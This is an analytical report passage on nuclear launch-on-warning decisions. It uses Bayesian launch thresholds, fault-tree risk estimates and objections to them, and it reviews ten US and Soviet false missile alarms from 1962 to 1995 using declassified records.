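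If the two mistakes are equally bad, R is 1 and the threshold is 50%. For a missile launch, R is probably much higher. A mistaken launch would start a nuclear war, whereas holding back during a real attack would mean losing some missiles in a war that had already begun. The example uses an assumed R of 1,000. If a mistaken launch would kill 100 million people, this R means that launching promptly in a real attack would save 100,000.

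With an R of 1,000, the posterior odds must exceed 1,000 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. The evidence therefore needs a likelihood ratio above R divided by the prior odds, which is 7.8 million in the ordinary year and about 64,000 in the 30-day crisis. Even in the crisis, the alert in the running example raises the probability to only 94%, which leaves the odds too low by a factor of 64. Counting the crisis twice would raise the apparent probability to 99.95%, above the threshold, without any new evidence.

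Given the evidence, the formula can also be solved for the highest R at which a launch would still be the better choice. The table assumes that satellites and radar each provide a likelihood ratio of 999 and that their errors are independent.

| Evidence | Posterior odds of attack | Launch is the better choice only if R is below |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor type, ordinary year | 0.13 to 1 | 0.13 |
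| One sensor type, crisis | 16 to 1 | 16 |
| Both sensor types, ordinary year | 128 to 1 | 128 |
| Both sensor types, crisis | 15,600 to 1 | 15,600 |

Under these assumptions, launching on one sensor type in a crisis makes sense only if a mistaken launch is less than 16 times as bad as a withheld one. If R is 1,000, even confirmation by both sensor types would not justify a launch in the ordinary year.

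In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe derive the same rule and estimate the losses from records of past wars. They conclude that no achievable false-alarm rate would justify launching on warning if the launch could lead to retaliation of any size. Launching can be justified if sensors can establish an upper limit on the attack's size. In their example, satellites confirm that only ten missiles are coming and that each can kill at most a million people, and a likelihood ratio of about 6 is then enough to justify launching.

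That ratio is so low partly because they assume NATO has an 8.8% chance of being attacked each year, a figure based on all kinds of wars between states since 1816. Because the figure covers a whole year, using it to judge a single warning event greatly overstates the prior. Their calculation counts only combat deaths as losses.

### Steps that leaders can reverse

Starting bomber engines wastes fuel if the alert is false and saves valuable minutes if it is real, so R for this measure is far below 1. The table uses assumed values of R for three measures.

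| Measure | R | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed, ordinary year | Likelihood ratio needed, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start bomber engines | 0.01 | 1% | 78 | 0.64 |
| Send bombers to holding positions | 1 | 50% | 7,800 | 64 |
| Launch missiles | 1,000 | 99.9% | 7.8 million | 64,000 |

The running example's alert would justify starting the bombers' engines in either period, as US crews did during the false alert of June 1980. It would justify sending the bombers up only during the crisis, and it would not justify launching missiles in either period. During the crisis, any suspicious event has a 1.5% chance of being an attack before the detector reports anything, which is enough to justify starting the engines. Commanders would have to start the engines about six times in 30 days or keep the crews at higher readiness throughout.

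US procedures have long treated bombers and missiles differently. In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) explains that the head of the Strategic Air Command could order bombers into the air to protect them once NORAD had identified a threat. The bombers would fly to holding positions and wait for orders to attack or return. Only the president could order a missile launch.

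Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that around 1960, National Security Council planners considered the ability to recall bombers an important advantage and doubted that US doctrine would allow anyone to launch missiles solely on the basis of a warning. President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning kept the distinction, requiring the country to be ready to launch "recallable bomber forces" on warning but ruling out relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner".

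Even a step that leaders can reverse may have irreversible consequences. Standley and colleagues point out that if a false alarm sends bombers into the air, the other side may have to decide whether to launch on its own warning. That possibility raises R. If R for sending up the bombers rose from 1 to 20, the threshold would rise from 50% to 95%, and the alert in the crisis would no longer meet it.

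### How submarines and waiting change R

A country with missile submarines that can survive an attack can still retaliate if it loses its land-based missiles, so holding back during a real attack does less harm and R is higher. If a country without such submarines had an R of 100, its threshold would be 99%, and it would need a likelihood ratio of 6,400 in the crisis. If submarines cut the harm from holding back to a tenth, R would rise to 1,000 and the required ratio to 64,000.

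Several US officials and analysts reasoned similarly, according to the National Security Archive. In 1975, researchers at the policy research organisation RAND concluded that preserving land-based missiles was not important enough to require launching them under attack. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense in the 1960s, reportedly said that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the post, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive.

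The benefit of a prompt launch also depends on what the missiles would hit. In 1979, William Odom, a White House adviser, objected that some targets in the launch-under-attack plan were silos that the Soviet Union would already have emptied. He added that the explosions could destroy US warheads arriving in a later strike. Both problems reduce the benefit of a prompt launch, so they also raise R.

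#### Waiting for radar

Leaders can often wait a few minutes for better evidence and still launch, so they are rarely choosing between launching now and never launching. When they can wait, the only loss from waiting is that of launching later, which may be close to zero while enough time remains.

In the running example, suppose that satellites have produced the 94% posterior and that radar would detect 99.9% of real attacks and confirm 0.1% of false alarms. If the radar confirms the attack, the posterior rises to 99.99%. If the radar detects nothing, it falls to 1.5%. Either result would settle whether the probability meets a 99.9% threshold.

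If waiting had a 2% chance of losing the opportunity to launch, its expected harm would be only a fiftieth of the harm from never launching. The R for launching immediately would therefore be about 50,000 instead of 1,000. As the deadline approaches, the chance of losing the opportunity rises and R falls back towards 1,000.

Waiting is much harder when the missiles seem to come from a submarine. Barrett and colleagues assumed the following decision times, in minutes, based on earlier estimates.

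| Apparent attack | After one sensor type: range (most likely) | After two sensor types: range (most likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile, United States | 15–25.5 (20.25) | 8–22.5 (15.25) |
| Submarine missile, United States | 0–5.5 (3.25) | 0–2.5 (0) |
| Intercontinental missile, Russia | 9–23 (16) | 2–20 (11) |
| Submarine missile, Russia | 0–1 (0) | 0–1 (0) |

Waiting for radar to confirm an intercontinental missile takes about five minutes and usually leaves enough time to decide. For a submarine-launched missile aimed at the United States, waiting would probably use all the time available. Marsh added up the steps of detection, assessment and launch and similarly estimated that the president would have 14 to 21 minutes for an intercontinental missile and zero to three for a submarine-launched one.

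A short decision time also leaves more false alarms unresolved. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time officers need to resolve a possible launch follows an exponential distribution, with a mean most likely to be 3.5 minutes. The chance that an alarm remains unresolved after w minutes is then:

e^(−w ÷ 3.5)

When leaders act on one sensor type, this gives about 0.3% for an apparent intercontinental missile approaching the United States and 40% for an apparent submarine missile.

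#### Waiting for explosions

Leaders can also wait for nuclear detonations. The United States has a separate satellite system to detect them, and Hayes notes that Strategic Command requires an assessment of every one. A detonation removes most doubt about whether nuclear weapons have been used, but not about who used them. A terrorist bomb, for example, could be mistaken for the start of another country's attack.

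If leaders wait this long, an attack may destroy land-based missiles and the means of giving orders. But even without waiting, the launch order might not go out in time. A 1981 Pentagon study, which the National Security Archive published, found poor prospects for launching under attack, both in a surprise attack and when US forces were already on high alert. In the high-alert scenario, submarine missiles would hit command and communications sites 3.5 minutes after the first one broke the surface. No combination of systems and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time. Against such an attack, lowering the threshold would increase the risk from false alarms without making a successful launch much more likely.

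### Theatre and strategic warning

US Strategic Command's 2011 instruction on missile warning, SI 534-16, sets different standards for theatre and strategic warning. Theatre warning alerts forces in a region that a missile may be heading towards them. Such missiles arrive quickly, so the instruction allows an "increased likelihood of false event reports" for the sake of speed, as Hayes explains. Strategic warning, which concerns an attack on North America, must be "unambiguous". Elsewhere, this report calls such warning tactical because it comes from sensors.

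The threshold formula explains the difference. If taking shelter unnecessarily is a thousandth as bad as staying outside during an attack, R is 0.001 and people should take shelter when the probability of attack exceeds 0.1%. At that probability, the warnings would be worth having even though 999 in 1,000 would be false. Launching missiles, with an R of 1,000, requires odds of attack a million times higher.

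Better sensors can reduce both false reports and missed attacks, but they cannot remove the trade-off between them. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never reduce it to zero. Both kinds of warning use many of the same satellites, so much of the difference between them comes from the rules for releasing a report.

A report meant for one purpose can therefore mislead people who use it for another. The Missile Warning Center gives forces in a region a "worst case" account of an event, which is sensible for deciding whether to take cover but would overstate the probability of nuclear attack. Hayes worries that an error in a regional system could now spread to the global system within minutes or even seconds. Sending every user the same likelihood ratio, and letting each apply the prior and threshold for their own decision, would reduce this danger.

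Hayes also criticises how often the instruction requires "unambiguous" information, since real warning data are usually degraded in some way. Officers cannot tell from the word "unambiguous" whether a 94% probability is sufficient, but they could at least check whether the evidence met a required probability.

### Marsh's estimate of accidental war

Marsh estimated the average time until an accidental nuclear war under launch on warning and under launch under attack. The difference between the two estimates indicates how much protection a second sensor type provides. The calculation starts from six false alarms that led to threat assessment conferences between 1978 and 1980, which Marsh treats as a rate of about one a year.

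Under launch on warning, a single false alarm could lead to a mistaken launch. If the president always chose to launch, the average time until this happened would be about one year. Marsh calls this a lower bound, since a false alarm would also have to last long enough to convince the president.

Launch under attack requires false alarms from two sensor types to overlap for at least three minutes, the time Marsh allows for carrying out a launch order. For an intercontinental missile with a 30-minute flight, the second false alarm must therefore begin within 27 minutes of the first. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of one a year, the probability is:

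27 ÷ 525,600 = 0.000051

The denominator is the number of minutes in a year, which gives an average wait of about 19,500 years. For submarine missiles, which leave only nine minutes, the wait is 58,400 years. Marsh concluded that launch under attack was much safer, and that a president who followed it could be "virtually assured" of responding correctly.

The result depends on the false alarms being independent. If one in 100 had a cause that affected both sensor types' data, as the training tape did in November 1979, the average wait would fall from 19,500 years to about 100.

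Marsh's reassurance also leaves out the base rate. Two-sensor false alarms may be very rare, but attacks are rare too. If the chance of attack is 1% per year and such false alarms occur once every 19,500 years, about 99.5% of two-sensor alarms would be real. If they occur once a century, only half would be. Both figures are below the 99.9% needed when R is 1,000.

### The fault-tree model of Barrett and colleagues

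Marsh's calculation covers peacetime and leaves the president's decision out of the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues modelled both calm periods and crises, and included the chance that leaders would launch. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a failure, in this case a US or Russian launch in response to a mistaken indication of attack.

The tree has three starting points. The first is a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference. The second occurs in a crisis, when an alarm comes from one sensor type and officers cannot resolve it in time. The third is a nuclear terrorist attack, which might be mistaken for an attack by the other country. Each leads to a launch only if it reaches the level at which leaders consider launching and they decide to go ahead.

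Because many of the inputs are uncertain, Barrett and colleagues gave each a range and ran the model 10,000 times with different values. They assumed that the Russian warning system resembles the American one, and used US false-alarm rates from 1977 to 1983. In their base case, leaders might believe a false alarm in calm periods as well as crises, while in a second case they would launch only during a crisis. The table shows the preprint's results.

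| Yearly probability of a mistaken launch | Possible in calm and crisis | Possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% interval | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The mean falls by about half when the model rules out launches in calm periods, so about half the risk in the base case comes from crises. In the model, the yearly chance of a crisis ranges from 0 to 6%, with 2% most likely, and a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. On average, the two countries spend only about 0.16% of the time in a crisis, or 14 hours a year. An hour of crisis is therefore roughly 600 times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

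#### The assumed chance of launch

The size of the risk depends heavily on how likely leaders are to launch on a mistaken warning, for which there are almost no data. When something has never happened in n opportunities, Barrett and colleagues begin by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After n opportunities, this method gives an average probability of:

1 ÷ (n + 2)

They found no relevant case during a crisis, so n is 0 and the average chance of launch is one half. For calm periods they counted one case, in 1995, when Russian leaders considered responding to a Norwegian research rocket but did not launch. With n equal to 1, the average chance is one third.

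If the true chance were 1% in both periods, the mean yearly risk would fall from 0.02 to about 0.0005. If it were 1% in calm periods but still one half in a crisis, about 97% of the remaining risk would come from crises. Most of the original 600-fold difference, however, comes from the model's lower standard of evidence in a crisis, because the original chances of one half in a crisis and one third in calm periods differ only by a factor of 1.5.

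The results also imply that a crisis would have roughly a one in three chance of leading to a mistaken launch. This is the mean crisis risk of 0.01 a year divided by the average yearly chance of a crisis, 2.7%. A leader who followed the threshold formula with an R of 1,000 would never launch on a single alert like the one in the running example. The model's figure of one half therefore reflects ignorance about what leaders would do rather than a policy that anyone has adopted.

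Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions probably overstate some of the probabilities, while failures missing from the model would make the total too low. They also checked the results against history, but 37 years without a mistaken launch can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above 8%. Hellman considers 10% a year almost surely too high for full-scale nuclear war from any cause, so the top of the model's interval, 7%, is close to a figure that already looks implausible.

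The model is more useful for comparing policies, because some of the doubtful assumptions affect the estimates for both policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to resolve false alarms. The median yearly risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.003 in the base case, and from 0.003 to 0.0003 if launches were possible only in a crisis. Keeping both countries' forces at lower alert half the time would cut the base-case median only to 0.005.

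A later RAND paper observed that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

### Objections to a numerical launch threshold

#### Nobody can measure the losses

R compares losses that have no common unit. A mistaken launch could kill tens of millions of people, while failing to launch might cost a country its ability to defend itself or its allies. Counting only deaths makes the calculation possible but leaves out much of what leaders care about. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* notes that analysts often do not even know whether a proposed measure, such as reducing arsenals, would do more good than harm.

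Leaders compare how bad a mistaken launch would be with how bad a withheld one would be, whether or not they express the ratio as a number, R. Anyone willing to launch at a 94% probability of attack is acting as if R were below 16. Leaders may find it easier to say whether R is above 16 than to choose an exact value. If they agree that it is, they should not launch on that evidence, even if one thinks R is 100 and another thinks it is a million.

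#### The probabilities are too uncertain

According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty, so a threshold of 99.9% may look much more exact than the posterior probability it is compared with.

A range can still be enough to rule out a launch. If the chance of attack in the crisis is between 1% and 10% before the alert, it is between 61% and 94% after it, which is still below the launch threshold. Uncertainty is a greater problem when a calculation appears to justify launching. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one harmless event in 64,000 produces evidence strong enough to meet the crisis threshold, developers would need about 192,000 harmless events, none of which produced such evidence. At the 1979 rate, collecting that many events would take nearly 2,500 years.

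Evidence from two sensor types could reach the required likelihood ratio, but only if their errors are assumed to be independent. Treating the threshold as a minimum is therefore safer. Leaders would not launch if the posterior probability of attack were below it, and even above it they would still have to ask whether a shared fault could explain the data.

#### A number cannot make a launch lawful

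Hayes reads the laws of armed conflict as obliging governments to do everything possible to avoid a nuclear war, and considers sharing warning procedures with other nuclear powers a minimum first step. On that view, a government could not justify a mistaken launch merely by showing that the posterior probability of attack had exceeded its launch threshold.

A 1978 Pentagon study, published by the National Security Archive, noted that launch under attack would need a way to transfer authority quickly to a well-informed successor if communications with the president failed. It also argued that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but should not have to. A probability threshold can help an authorised person recognise weak evidence, but it solves neither of these problems and cannot give anyone the right to launch.

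#### A high threshold may weaken deterrence

The formula applies once an alert arrives, but a government's launch policy can affect whether an attack happens. In 1970 Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, argued that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make attacking US missile fields "relatively risky and unattractive". An adversary who knew that the United States would launch only when nearly certain of an attack might see a better chance of destroying US missiles on the ground.

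In the running example, the 30-day crisis has 6.4 harmless events, and one in 999 produces an alert this strong, so a policy of launching on a single alert would carry about a 0.64% chance of a mistaken launch. If a mistaken war and a deliberate one would be equally bad, the policy would be worthwhile only if deterrence lowered the chance of attack by more than 0.64 percentage points. If harmless launches that resemble an attack made false alerts ten times as common, the reduction would have to be more than six points, over half of the assumed 10% chance of attack.

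Nobody can measure an effect that small, and it might be the opposite. Wayne Smith, an analyst at the National Security Council in the early 1970s, warned that launch on warning could encourage either side to act rashly in a crisis. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, worried about the vulnerability of US missiles but still called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis.

A government can also try to get the deterrent effect without lowering its real threshold for launch. In 1975, the RAND researchers wanted the United States to be able to launch under attack, so that no adversary could count on destroying its missiles, but they advised against declaring this as policy. Reagan's directive was likewise meant to keep Soviet planners uncertain about the US response. The possibility of a prompt launch can deter an adversary even if leaders privately intend to wait.

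But the possibility is credible only if missiles are ready to fire within minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that this readiness significantly raises the risk of an accidental, unauthorised or mistaken attack, with no appreciable benefit to security. A high threshold would help leaders avoid a mistaken launch, but it would not prevent an accidental or unauthorised one.

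## What past false alarms show about crisis context

Someone has to judge an alert before leaders can compare a probability with a threshold. So far, nobody has launched a missile because of a false alarm. Writers often argue that officers doubted the warnings because relations were calm and nobody expected war. If so, the same alarm could lead to a launch in a crisis. Ten of the best-known false alarms, from October 1962 to January 1995, allow a rough test of this claim, and declassified memoranda record what US officials thought during several of them.

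### Rejecting on the prior or on the evidence

An officer can dismiss an alarm because an attack seemed very improbable beforehand (the prior) or because the data do not look like an attack (the likelihood ratio). A crisis takes away the first reason but leaves most of the second, so it matters which one officers relied on.

Official records can blur the difference between a low prior and evidence against an attack. On 21 June 1978, the Pentagon held a seven-minute threat assessment conference because of a computer error at PARCS, a radar in North Dakota. William Odom, who monitored such calls for President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote in *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) that the likelihood of an attack had been very low from the beginning. His reason was that satellites and more northerly radars should have reported a real attack before PARCS did, but his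 wording sounds like a low prior.

### October 1962: improvised radars in a real crisis

When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, its missile-warning radars faced north and could not have detected a launch from the island. The Air Force hurriedly turned three radars, in New Jersey, Texas and Alabama, towards Cuba. The political scientist Scott Sagan used log books, unit histories and interviews to reconstruct the operation in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which Kelly (2012) quotes at length in *Operation Falling Leaves*. Sagan found at least three serious false warnings, though the official reports afterwards mentioned none.

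The crew had unusually strong reason to expect an attack, because on 22 October President Kennedy had announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union.

The first alarm came on the afternoon of 26 October. Only the radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, was working, and nobody had arranged to tell its crew about American test launches from Florida. A Titan II missile on a test flight appeared on their screens. The crew expected a missile from Cuba to hit within five minutes of detection, and they were unsure for a few tense minutes, until the track showed the missile heading southeast, away from the United States. The Air Force then arranged for the radar sites to receive advance notice of launches.

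Two days later, the Moorestown radar crew told NORAD that a missile would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* explains that a simulation tape was playing when a satellite appeared on the radar. In Sagan's account, the crew explained the mistake only after 9:02 had passed without an explosion. The radar at Laredo, Texas, was not yet available to check the report. Soon after it began operating, its crew mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia, and NORAD again discounted the warning when no impact followed.

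The recorded reasons for rejecting these alarms were a missile's direction and the absence of explosions. Both would have been good reasons however likely war seemed. But in the second and third cases, commanders learned that the alarm was false only when the predicted impact did not happen. They could wait because one or two missiles could not have destroyed the American ability to retaliate. A report of 200 missiles would have made waiting much harder.

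The crisis also helped cause the alarms. Poorly trained contractors ran the control centre at Laredo and had no quick, accurate way to test the radar. The Alabama radar was out of operation for more than 16% of the emergency.

### US alarms in 1979 and 1980

#### 3 October 1979: a falling rocket body

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Odom into a threat assessment conference. Odom reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that one of three West Coast radars had indicated, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was a rocket body falling out of orbit.

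The duty officer was technically supposed to start another conference to bring in Brzezinski, the secretary of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom described listening to NORAD repeat its "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

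The officer rejected the alarm based on thin evidence. A predicted impact in the open ocean would also be unlikely in a real attack, though Odom did not give this as a reason. Relations with the Soviet Union were strained but well short of a crisis. Two days earlier, Carter had addressed the nation about a Soviet brigade in Cuba.

#### 9 November 1979: test data in the live system

On 9 November 1979, screens at several command posts showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the episode to Carter in a memorandum. Odom passed it to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

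Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately recognise the data as false. Within a minute, however, officials at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who received some data directly from the sensors, noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff soon noticed them too. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display. According to Brown, officials concluded in less than six minutes that the alarm was false.

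Lin's argument that an AI system would almost certainly have believed this attack was real applies only to a system that relied on NORAD's processed data. A system with its own links to the satellites and radars would have had strong evidence against an attack.

Accounts conflict on several points. According to the National Security Archive's headline for a later document release, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes unless NORAD was still sending out a false assessment that other command posts had rejected. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen a very high probability of a false alarm almost from the outset, a more confident account than Brown's. The cause is also disputed. Press reports blamed a training tape loaded by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012)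 describes test software that somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander did not know whether a person, the computer or both were at fault.

Brown assured Carter that no US nuclear forces had raised their alert level. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that the launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president. The Department of State (1979) told NATO allies that the fighters had launched because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been no such alert.

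The most famous story about this alarm may partly describe a different one. Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defense, heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that no other warning system had detected an attack. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November 1979. But the hour and the numbers are closer to those of 3 June 1980, when a false alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and the missile count on one display rose from 2 to 200 and then 2,020. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back, even though there was no crisis on either date.

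#### 15 March 1980: a Soviet training launch

On 15 March 1980, sensors correctly detected missiles that Soviet forces had launched from the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that such launches were not unusual, but this time the area where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Strategic Air Command changed its readiness, and the president's emergency aircraft began to roll. Officers ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes, when they had determined that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

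Odom mentioned two missiles, whereas Hart and Goldwater counted four. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes this alarm to the Mount Hebo radar in Oregon, which it also lists as the source of the October 1979 alarm. The missiles' path showed that they were not an attack. Confirmation by a second type of sensor would not have shown this, because satellites and radar could both have correctly reported a launch.

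#### 3 and 6 June 1980: a faulty chip

The faults of June 1980 began with a minor incident on 28 May, when the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, a display at the alternate command centre showed 9,000. The data disappeared before anyone acted.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives a timeline of the false alarm on 3 June. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 missiles and then 200, and within two minutes the command sent bomber crews to start their engines. Four minutes later, the display showed 2,020. Twelve minutes after the first false data, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all supposedly landed already.

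According to Hart and Goldwater, officers told the Senate investigators that they had rejected the data for three reasons, all concerning the evidence: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real launch would produce, and different command posts saw different things. A chip at NORAD had been randomly putting the number 2 into outgoing messages that should have contained only zeros. Brown wrote that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the same displays also showed whether the sensors had detected anything.

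The response continued even though officers doubted the attack was real. The president's emergency aircraft taxied into position and stopped there, according to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had found no threat, and stayed up for several hours. Budura (1980) records in *3/6 June False Indications* that the Atlantic Command then incorrectly reported signs of submarine missiles. Accounts differ on why the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, while Brown's timetable suggests the officer was reacting to the latest false display.

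On 6 June, the false data returned while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines again, but NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data. GAO lists this as a threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) and Brown's memorandum both state that officers kept the incident below that level.

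Officers may have rejected the 6 June alarm faster because they knew the computer had produced similar errors three days before. They had good reason to expect another error, which changed the prior odds by raising the expected number of harmless events, not through any change in relations between governments. Repeated errors can also make a real attack easier to dismiss. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that followed erroneous data.

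### Soviet and Russian alarms

#### 26 September 1983: Petrov

On 26 September 1983, a newly installed Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched a few missiles, usually given as five. Sunlight reflected from high clouds probably caused the false alarm. According to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, later said he had defied protocol by refusing to pass on the alert. His best-known reason was that a real American attack would have involved many more missiles. He also distrusted the new system.

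Soviet fear of attack was unusually high in 1983. On 1 September, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and RYAN was already searching for signs of an American first strike. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a US intelligence review's conclusion that the United States may have inadvertently placed relations on a "hair trigger". The most intense war scare began about two months after Petrov's alarm. Records in *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) suggest that it combined genuine fear with posturing.

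Petrov's reason for doubting the warning was about the evidence, but it depended on a belief about American plans. A report of five missiles is strong evidence against an attack only if any real attack would be much larger. An officer who expected the United States to start with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders would have found the same report more alarming.

The World probably exaggerates the danger when it says that only Petrov's doubts stopped the Soviets from launching nuclear missiles in retaliation. Soviet procedures normally required radars to confirm satellite warnings, and senior leaders still had to order a launch. The public account also relies heavily on Petrov's later recollections, whereas officials wrote accounts of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 within days or weeks.

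#### 25 January 1995: a Norwegian research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crew. The rocket's early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine.

Russia's relations with the United States were far better than during the Cold War, but this alarm apparently reached a higher level of command than any of the other nine. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase that connects the president to Russia's nuclear command system. Within minutes, officers determined that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Analysts disagree about how seriously anyone considered a launch, and some suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated the episode.

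### Did low tension save the day?

The claim is usually made about the false alarm of November 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that there was some scepticism from the beginning because US-Soviet tension was low, and that the radars detected no attack. The table compares all ten alarms.

| Alarm | Political context | Main recorded reason for rejection | Highest known response |
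|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 1962, Moorestown | Acute crisis | Missile flying away | Alarm at the radar site |
| 28 October 1962, Moorestown | Acute crisis | No explosion at the predicted time | Warning to NORAD |
| 28 October 1962, Laredo | Crisis starting to ease | No impact | Warning to NORAD |
| 3 October 1979 | Strained relations | No second radar, impact time passing | Threat assessment conference |
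| 9 November 1979 | Strained relations | Silent satellites and radars | Fighters and president's aircraft took off |
| 15 March 1980 | Tense after the invasion of Afghanistan | Missiles landed in Kamchatka | Bomber command changed readiness |
| 3 June 1980 | Tense | Silent sensors, illogical and conflicting displays | Bombers started engines, Pacific command aircraft took off |
| 6 June 1980 | Tense | Silent sensors, conflicting displays | Bombers started engines |
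| 26 September 1983 | Very tense | Too few missiles | Petrov withheld the alert |
| 25 January 1995 | Calm | Rocket not heading for Russia | President alerted |

Three of the ten alarms occurred in an acute crisis, all within three days in 1962. The main recorded reason for rejecting an alarm was never that war was improbable. The alarm in the calmest period reached a president. Relations were worse in June 1980 than in November 1979 because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in between, but officers still recognised the false data within minutes.

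However, the prior may have influenced people who did not mention it, since officials rarely write down an assumption they all share. Brown was also explaining failures to the president, so he had more reason to praise the system's safeguards than to admit that officers had not expected a war. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) contains a press summary in which defence officials said that the November alert had been "taken skeptically". Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, noted that such alerts were not rare and worried about "complacency" in handling them.

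In the running example, if a radar that would detect 99.9% of real attacks detects nothing, the posterior probability of attack falls to 1.5% even in the 30-day crisis, and to about 0.01% in the ordinary year. Officers should doubt the alert in both situations. In November 1979 and June 1980, neither satellites nor radars detected an attack. If that evidence was as strong as in the example, officers did not need low tension as a reason to doubt the alerts.

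Now suppose officers fear sabotage or jamming and think the radar would miss 10% of real attacks. If the radar again detects nothing, the probability of attack is 1.3% in the ordinary year but 61% in the crisis. Calm relations therefore give the most protection when the evidence against an attack is ambiguous.

Blair described crisis rules under which one type of sensor was enough for high confidence in an attack. These rules suggest which alarms were most sensitive to the political situation. The radar report of 3 October 1979 could have met that standard, and so could the Soviet launch of 15 March 1980 until its path became clear. The false data of November 1979 and June 1980 would not have met it, because no sensor had detected a missile, unless officers had treated the sensors that reported nothing as sabotaged. Low tension is therefore a poor explanation for the outcome in November 1979,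 although writers usually offer it for that case. It is a better explanation for the outcomes of the less famous alarms of October 1979 and March 1980.

### Why the record is biased

None of the ten alarms led to a launch, and neither has any other false alarm. Without a mistaken launch for comparison, researchers can't tell whether calm relations, silent sensors or cautious officers prevented disaster or just happened to be present. If one of these alarms had started a nuclear war, few people might now be able to study the others.

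Survival is still some evidence of safety, but weak evidence when there are so few cases. If each of the three alarms in 1962 had independently carried a 30% chance of a mistaken launch, all three would still have ended safely about a third of the time. At 95% confidence, three safe outcomes rule out only launch probabilities above 63% per alarm, and ten rule out only those above 26%. Even these limits assume the alarms were alike, and most of them never reached anyone who could order a launch.

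The record is also incomplete. The public did not know about the incident of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) announced the release of further records from 1977 to 1980. In one of them, a note from June 1978, Odom called that day's threat assessment conference the third of the year. With the four that Hart and Goldwater listed for 1979 and 1980, that makes at least seven, whereas Marsh used six false alarms for 1978 to 1980. GAO reported in 1985 that NORAD's false events had not stopped, but later American cases are much less well documented.

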